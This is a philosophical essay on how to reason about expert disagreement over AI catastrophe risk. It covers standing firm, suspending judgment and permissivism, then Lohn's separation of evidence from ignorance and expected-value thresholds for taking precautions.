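One option is to stand firm. The metaphysician Peter van Inwagen suggests that a philosopher may have an insight she can't pass on to her opponent. If so, her opponent lacks some of her evidence, and she needn't be troubled that he disagrees. Feldman replies that private evidence doesn't help if the other person has some too. He imagines two people with equally good eyesight looking out of a window. One seems to see the dean standing in the middle of the quad, and the other sees nobody there. Neither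 can share their experience, but both should start to wonder what has gone wrong.

Jennifer Lackey defends standing firm only when your case was extremely strong before the disagreement. If a colleague suddenly denies that 2 + 2 = 4, you should suspect that something is wrong with the colleague. Christensen objects with a lottery example. You check a friend's ticket and find that it lost, as you expected, since only one ticket in a million wins. Then she checks it herself and shouts "I won!" Your case was extremely strong, but you would be wrong to conclude that she can't read numbers. Either way, neither side's case about AI is as strong as the case that 2 + 2 = 4.

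*The Epistemology of Disagreement* argues that philosophers shouldn't look for a single rule, because probability theory implies that people should revise their views in some cases and keep them in others. That seems right, but applying it requires estimating how reliable each person is, and for AI nobody has the track record needed to do that.

Feldman recommends **suspending judgment** when equally well-placed people reach opposite conclusions, and he thinks even deep disagreements can end this way. Alvin Plantinga and others object that this advice defeats itself. Equally well-placed philosophers disagree about whether to suspend judgment, so by his own rule Feldman should suspend judgment about that too. Christensen replies that even very modest advice can defeat itself in this way. For example, someone who has thought about a question for ten minutes should defer to a thousand better-informed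 people who disagree. That is good advice, even though a thousand better-informed people could conceivably reject it.

A more practical drawback of suspending judgment about AI is that it is vague. A person who neither believes nor disbelieves the danger claim might give it a probability of 30 percent or 70 percent, and the difference could greatly affect what they do next.

**One option is to accept that the evidence permits more than one view.** Schoenfield defends this position, called *permissivism*, in *Permission to Believe* (2014). She quotes Gideon Rosen's example of paleontologists who have studied the same evidence but disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. They needn't be irrational, because they may have different but equally reasonable standards for judging evidence. She also asks how many black ravens you must see before it is rational to believe that all ravens are black.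 If the evidence permits only one view, there must be an exact number, perhaps 28, and it is hard to believe that reason alone could reveal it.

Roger White objects that if the evidence permitted either view, holding one of them would be arbitrary. Schoenfield replies that it isn't arbitrary to the believer, who thinks her own standards are likely to lead her to the truth and doesn't think that about tossing a coin. Her opponent thinks the same about his standards, so Schoenfield's reply explains how both can be reasonable but doesn't help someone who is undecided.

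*Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* argues that permissivism struggles to explain how much philosophers disagree, and the same worry applies to disagreement about AI. One reasonable person might want to see 20 ravens before generalising and another 40, but it would be odd if one needed only 20 and another more than 3,000. The gap between the two groups was about that large, since the concerned participants' 20 percent is 167 times the sceptics' 0.12 percent. Permissivism also allows only that both sides may be reasonable, not that both are right.

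### Ignorance and chance

You might give a coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads because you have tossed it a thousand times, or because you have never seen it and have no idea whether it is fair. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) proposes reporting these two kinds of uncertainty separately. He uses the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

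- Only one side definitely has a star, so your *Belief* in rolling a star is 1/6.
- Only two sides definitely don't have one, so its *Plausibility* is 4/6.
- A third of the sides you have seen have a star, so you might estimate its *probability* at 1/3.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility represents the half of the die you haven't seen. Lohn suggests asking experts to rate separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe, and treating the rest as ignorance. To get a probability, he divides the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe by the combined strength of the evidence on both sides.

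He then takes the estimates of 0.1 and 25 percent from the start of the eight-week debate and shows that they could hide some agreement:

| | Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

On these numbers, the two groups think the case for a catastrophe is equally weak, and disagree only about the case against it and how much they don't know. Nobody asked the participants these questions, so the numbers are only a possibility. Lohn himself thinks the concerned group probably saw more evidence for a catastrophe, given their argument about less intelligent species dying out. Still, it would be useful to know whether the groups disagree mostly about how much they don't know, because more research on AI agents might then shrink the disagreement.

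Combining experts' assessments is harder with this method. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. If each expert is ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32 percent, higher than either's alone, because both have evidence for a catastrophe and neither has evidence against it. If each expert instead assigns the rest to there being no catastrophe, a standard combination rule gives about 4 percent. Another rule, which treats conflict between experts as ignorance, gives 3 percent. Lohn acknowledges that the different rules can give strange and varied results, and he recommends asking experts for probabilities as well.

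Ignorance also makes almost anything plausible. If you know nearly nothing about a new kind of agent, it is highly plausible both that people will lose control of it and that they won't. A high Plausibility for a frightening outcome may therefore mean only that nobody has investigated the question.

### Acting before the tie breaks

People often have to act before they know what to believe. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 50. If the probability of the loss is p, the precaution saves 50 × p on average, so it is worth buying when:

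50 × p > 1, or p > 2%

You don't have to believe that the loss will happen. Most people who insure their homes against fire expect never to have one.

Even if the danger claim and the tool claim are equally likely, the chance of losing control can be far below 50 percent. Suppose that chance is 10 percent if the danger claim is true and 0.1 percent if the tool claim is true. At even odds, the overall chance is about 5 percent, so the precaution is worth taking. It remains worth taking unless the probability of the danger claim falls below about 19 percent, so the decision is the same whether the tie-breakers put that probability at 57 or 62 percent.

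These numbers assume that the precaution always works. If it worked only half the time, it would be worth taking only if the risk were above 4 percent. And sometimes a small change in belief does matter. The two halfway points between the forecasters were 10 and 1.7 percent, on opposite sides of the 2 percent threshold, so people who agreed to split the difference could still disagree about whether to act.

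High stakes make a precaution worth taking at a lower probability of harm, but they are not evidence that the danger is real. An expensive house is no more likely to catch fire because its owner would lose more. People who want precautions may be tempted to exaggerate the probability, and people who dislike them may be tempted to play it down, but both can argue about how burdensome the precautions are instead.

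If the stakes are large enough, this reasoning can justify almost anything. With a loss of 5 million instead of 50, the threshold is one in 5 million, and nobody can estimate a probability that small for something that has never happened. Noahpinion's *My Thoughts on AI Safety* objects that people can imagine unforeseen catastrophes from many technologies, such as video games so entrancing that everyone stops having children. A society that took every such story seriously would never invent anything. This is a good objection to acting on a bare possibility, but it is less convincing against a risk of several percent that is based on how existing agents behave.

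In *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?*, Huemer says that people are unlikely to build an evil superintelligence but should still try to avoid it because so much is at stake, and he is glad that researchers are working on AI safety. But AI might also help people deflect an asteroid or cure a pandemic, and he thinks it is more likely to save humanity from extinction than to cause it. So he would continue developing AI while making it safer.

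Huemer is right to count the benefits, though he gives no numbers for them. If a precaution with a burden of 1 also delays benefits worth 2, its total burden is 3, and the threshold for taking it rises from 2 to 6 percent. The 5 percent risk in the example would no longer justify it. But his argument works better against stopping AI than against building it carefully. Keeping an agent off the live internet while testing it for cyberattacks would hardly delay any cures, whereas a ten-year halt to all AI research might delay many.
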